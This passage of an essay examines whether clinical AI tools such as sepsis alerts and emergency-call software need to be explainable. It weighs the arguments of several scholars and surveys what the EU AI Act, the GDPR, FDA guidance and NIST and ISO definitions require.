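Nearly all of this advice is compatible with repeating the lactate and looking for an infection as the next step. The positions differ more when there is hardly any time to check. In *To explain or not to explain?*, Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) examine software that analyzes emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognize about 75% of these cases unaided. In a study of past calls, the software detected more cases than the dispatchers had, and faster.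 But in a randomized trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognize significantly more cases than dispatchers without them, and they rarely acted on the alerts adequately.

The 2022 paper suggests that dispatchers may not have trusted the software, which raised many false alarms and gave no reasons. It argues that a dispatcher who disagrees with an unexplained alert can only obey it or ignore it, so the software does not really support the dispatcher's decision. This overlooks the trial's protocol, which required dispatchers to respond to an alert by asking the caller again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. An explanation that highlighted the caller's words might have persuaded more dispatchers to ask, but so might better training or fewer false alarms. The trial did not compare alerts with and without explanations, so it does not show whether explanations would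 have helped.

### Where the two sides still disagree

There is mostly no need to choose between validation and explainability. Gerdes wants both, as do Amann and colleagues, who accept that performance alone can be sufficient where nobody can provide an explanation. By 2022, Amann and her new co-authors had moved further towards the middle. They advised against any general legal requirement for explainability and recommended assessing each system separately. The dispute about consent is also smaller, because the information that Amann and colleagues want patients to have about a system does not conflict with London's claim that doctors can use treatments whose mechanisms are unknown.

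Whether explanations help doctors recognize wrong advice is a factual question that better definitions cannot answer, and experiments so far have had mixed results. If explanations do not help, the best argument for showing them to doctors is much weaker, though developers could still use them to find faults.

A moral dispute remains about patients who are denied scarce treatment. Rueda, Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, argue that fair procedures require explainability when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources. Blackman and Veerapen agree that this rules out opaque systems that decide by themselves, but think that a human decision-maker can give the patient reasons and hear an appeal. That works only if the decision-maker has reasons of her own. If she gives the last intensive-care bed to whoever the program ranks highest, she can tell the other patient only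 that the program ranked him lower. Statistics may convince him that the ranking is usually right, but he could still fairly ask what counted against him.

Some hospitals will have to choose between accuracy and readability. Suppose an opaque program catches 90 of every 100 cases of sepsis and the best readable one catches 88, with equally many false alarms. London's argument favours the opaque program because it catches two more cases, while Rudin's favours the readable one because staff can check it for faults that testing did not reveal. These benefits are hard to compare because the hospital can only guess how many patients an undiscovered fault might harm.

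## What laws and standards ask for

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires that hospitals be able to make sense of a high-risk system's output. It does not require a medical model to be readable, and hospitals may be able to make sense of an opaque model's output too, so the hospital could buy either of those sepsis programs under the Act. American law exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, a doctor can check the basis for its advice.

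### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The Act calls the company that supplies a system the provider and the organization that uses it the deployer. Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and anything likely to make it less accurate. Only one required item mentions explanation. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. On a natural reading, this item doesn't apply to a system that has no such capabilities.

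The Act does not define "interpret", as Kiseleva and colleagues pointed out in 2022, when it was still a proposal. They also examined ten older EU laws that require transparency and found that none defined it. In Article 13, interpreting an output seems close to the ability that Speith and colleagues call recognizing, since the hospital has to know what a score stands for and for which patients it is reliable. Interpreting does not seem to mean simplifying an explanation or examining a model's internals.

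The deployer of a sepsis program is normally the hospital, so its IT department could understand the instructions perfectly while no doctor had read them. Article 14 deals with the people who actually oversee the system. According to the European Commission's text of Article 14, providers must enable these people to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and notice when it behaves abnormally
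- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly, for example with the interpretation tools available
- disregard or reverse an output, or stop the system.

This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a person to understand the system, but she only has to understand its capacities and limitations. A doctor who knew that a program often misses sepsis in dialysis patients could have this understanding even if she had no idea how the program calculates a score. Providers also only have to *enable* understanding, "as appropriate and proportionate", so they can comply even if some doctors never achieve it.

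*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the Act for focusing on providers, which leaves it poorly equipped to address bias caused by design and context. It also discusses how hard the awareness requirement will be to enforce. Awareness may not be enough anyway, since planted errors misled the physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI.

Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to all AI systems, but lawmakers weakened it in July 2026. Hospitals previously had to aim for a "sufficient" level of literacy among staff. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they must take measures to support literacy but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

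### When the high-risk duties begin

The same regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 13, 14 and 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, including medical devices. A device counts as high-risk under Annex I only if it needs an independent assessment before sale, as nearly all medical device software does under current European rules.

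A company that has sold at least one unit of a system, such as a sepsis program, before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but it is unclear whether every public hospital counts as a public authority.

The duties on providers of medical devices may also be reduced before they take effect. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where product safety laws already give equivalent protection, and it may limit Articles 13 and 14 in those cases. The 2026 regulation went further for machinery by moving it to a part of Annex I where those two articles do not apply directly. The Commission's 2025 proposal on medical devices would do the same for those devices.

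### Whether a patient can demand an explanation

Article 86 is the only provision in the EU AI Act that gives a person affected by a decision a right to an explanation. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision is based on the system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects, and when the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

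Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives patients a right to an explanation of the hospital's decision, not of the model's output. Suppose a patient waited four hours in the emergency department because a program had ranked him as low-risk. The hospital could tell him that the nurse used the ranking to set the order, that he had no fever, and that she saw no reason to overrule the program. That explanation might satisfy Article 86 even if it didn't cover how the program calculated his rank.

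The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, so most software that counts as a medical device falls outside it. A woman could not use Article 86 to ask about a density rating from the mammogram classifier. But Annex III includes emergency patient triage, the evaluation of emergency calls, and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare services, so the Copenhagen software that listens for cardiac arrests would be covered. The 2026 regulation provides for products that fall under both annexes. A sepsis alert for patients already on a ward is probably not a triage system, but it could become one if a hospital bought it to decide which patients doctors see first.

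It is also unclear when the right takes effect. The 2026 regulation postponed Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. A hospital could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to until then. A patient could reply that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted that.

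Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, takes this to mean that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has priority.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 gives people subject to such decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. Neither article mentions a right to an explanation, but Kiseleva and colleagues point to recital 71, a passage in the law's introduction that mentions explaining the decision.

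The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the credit agency claims that the information is a trade secret, the agency must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

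In the terms of Erasmus and colleagues, the full derivation of an output is an explanation, but the Court wants the person affected to have an interpretation of it that an ordinary person can follow. This interpretation must also faithfully describe the principles *actually* applied, so a plausible story about the model would not be enough.

A doctor normally decides whether to treat a patient for sepsis, so the decision isn't solely automated. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if somebody else draws strongly on it. If nurses send every patient with a score below 0.40 to the waiting room without further thought, the hospital may be in the same position as a bank that follows credit scores. The patient's right to information would then depend partly on how well the staff understand the program.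 Article 22 probably does not apply if they assess each score and often overrule it, but the patient has a stronger claim if they follow the score because they cannot judge it.

### Independent review in the United States

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration on the four criteria that software must meet:

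1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or patterns such as an ECG trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single test result or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment and does not replace the professional's judgment.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

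The fourth criterion is a condition for avoiding device regulation, so a company that keeps the basis for its software's recommendations secret can still sell the software if it meets the rules for devices. The first criterion excludes the mammogram classifier from the exemption, however well somebody explains its ratings. The third excludes programs that advise patients directly.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends describing the software's purpose, inputs, general method, training data and test results in plain language, even if the software is complex or secret. The screen should also show relevant facts about the patient and any missing data. This information doesn't show how the software derived its output, but the FDA adds that professionals will understand the basis for the output better if they can see how the logic applied to the patient.

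One of the FDA's examples is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram based on the medical record and the radiologist's report. It fails the fourth criterion because the doctor cannot tell which information it uses, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which key variables influenced the recommendation. Only the third is a failure to explain an output. The guidance describes no deletion test or other check that the variables shown are the ones that influenced the recommendation, so a plausible but unfaithful list might go unnoticed.

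The guidance partly addresses the doctor's understanding. It assumes that she has enough time and training to assess the evidence, warns against giving her too much information, and notes that some developers may need to run usability tests.

The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because people under pressure have too little time to weigh other information. The FDA's guidance therefore lists an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device. A program that estimates long-term cardiovascular risk from a few ordinary measurements may avoid device regulation in practice, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours does not. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved the limit on urgent uses from the third criterion to the fourth in January 2026 but still did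 not define "time-critical".

This rule applies even to the invented program with only two findings, whose four possible results would fit on a pocket card. The doctor could check an alert against the card in seconds. The FDA treats urgency as a sign that doctors cannot review the basis for a recommendation, although the time they need also depends on how simple the program is. The rule's caution is still sensible, because a doctor who can check the sum quickly may need much longer to decide whether it makes sense for her patient.

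### Information about the model

Another set of federal rules applies to the software that American hospitals use for medical records. Since January 2025, developers seeking government certification have had to give users access to 31 items of information about any predictive tool they supply, such as its purpose, inputs, training data and test results. The items describe the model as a whole, so they would not explain why one patient scored 0.45. In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping this requirement, so a hospital that wants the information would be wise to ask for it in the contract.

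In 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, published non-binding joint principles on transparency for machine-learning medical devices. They recommend that companies tell users about a device's purpose, development and performance and, when available, its logic, meaning how it reached a result. The dependence on availability allows for devices that have no such account. The regulators define explainability as the degree to which that logic can be explained in a way a person can understand. They also recommend fitting the information to the user and the situation, since a surgeon needs less during an operation than a hospital deciding what to buy.

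### Official definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes explainability from interpretability in its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. Explainability concerns how a system works, and interpretability concerns what its output means given the system's purpose.

The distinction follows David Broniatowski's 2021 report for NIST, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (NIST IR 8367). He relies on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory that people store information in two forms at once, the exact details (verbatim) and the basic meaning (gist). People tend to base decisions on the gist. A doctor who reads 0.45 may remember the number, but she is more likely to act on the thought that this patient could well have sepsis and should not wait.

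For Broniatowski, an explanation accurately describes the mechanism behind an output, often so that developers can improve the system. An interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and to the user's goals, values and preferences. He reviews evidence that people differ in how much detail they want and how well they can extract the gist from it. A doctor who is comfortable with numbers may work out what a list of Shapley values means for her patient, while an equally good doctor may not. He concludes that designers should tailor a system's output to different kinds of users.

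For Erasmus and colleagues, interpretation means making an explanation plainer. Broniatowski starts with the output instead, so a nurse can interpret a score correctly without being told how the program produced it. His idea fits Article 13 better, but a clear gist can still be wrong. In the earlier invented record of 1,000 alerts, 45% of the patients had sepsis, but the figure fell to 12% when the doctor had not suspected it. "Nearly an even chance" would therefore be a good interpretation of the alert for patients in general, but a poor one for a patient whose doctor had not suspected sepsis.

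ISO and IEC have defined explainability in more than one way. Their general AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), defines it as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. An earlier report on software testing, ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020), defines explainability as the level of understanding of how a system reached a result, and interpretability as the level of understanding of how the underlying technology works. A program that displays two important factors beside each score could be explainable under the 2022 definition, but judging its explainability under the 2020 definition would require finding out what people had understood. NIST would count the two factors as, at most, a small part of the mechanism. A contract that requires "explainability" should therefore name the definition it uses.

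### A sepsis alert with a feature list

Suppose a company sells the two-finding sepsis program in Europe and the United States. When a patient's risk is 0.40 or more, the program displays an alert with the Shapley values of the two findings. For a patient with a risk of 0.45, the alert shows "raised lactate 0.25, low blood pressure 0.15".

| Rule | What the list contributes | What else the rule requires |
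|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Information that helps to explain the output | Instructions on accuracy, limits and the meaning of the score |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A possible aid to interpreting the score | Overseers who can recognize the program's limits and overrule it |
| AI Act, Article 86, if the hospital uses the program for triage | Perhaps one element of the decision | The hospital's account of the program's role and of its own decision |
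| GDPR, if staff draw strongly on the score | Which data counted | An intelligible account of how the program used them |
| US criterion for independent review | Nothing that would exempt an urgent alert | Compliance with the rules for devices |
| US rules for medical-record software, if they apply | Almost nothing | Information about how developers built and tested the model |

The list is weakest at showing how different data would have changed the result, which is what the Court of Justice suggested explaining. A patient who subtracted a Shapley value from his score would make the same mistake as the doctor in the earlier example. The company could avoid this by showing the four possible risks instead. With a larger model, it could rerun the program with different values and show the patient a few of the results.

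Meeting Article 14's requirements depends much more on the hospital. Suppose a doctor receives 30 alerts in a shift and needs two minutes to check each one against the patient's record, or an hour in total. If she has only ten minutes, she can check five and must accept or ignore the other 25 with little or no checking. Even if she has read the instructions and understood the list, she cannot oversee the program effectively. The company could reduce the number of false alarms, and the hospital could give her more time or share the alerts among more doctors.

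She also needs knowledge that is not in the list, such as what else can raise lactate. She should know how often alerts are right when the doctor doubts them, but the company cannot tell her this from its own tests if no doctors took part. The law firm DLA Piper recommends that organizations record and analyse cases where people override a system. If the hospital also recorded which of those patients turned out to have sepsis, it could give its doctors a figure like the 12% in the invented record.
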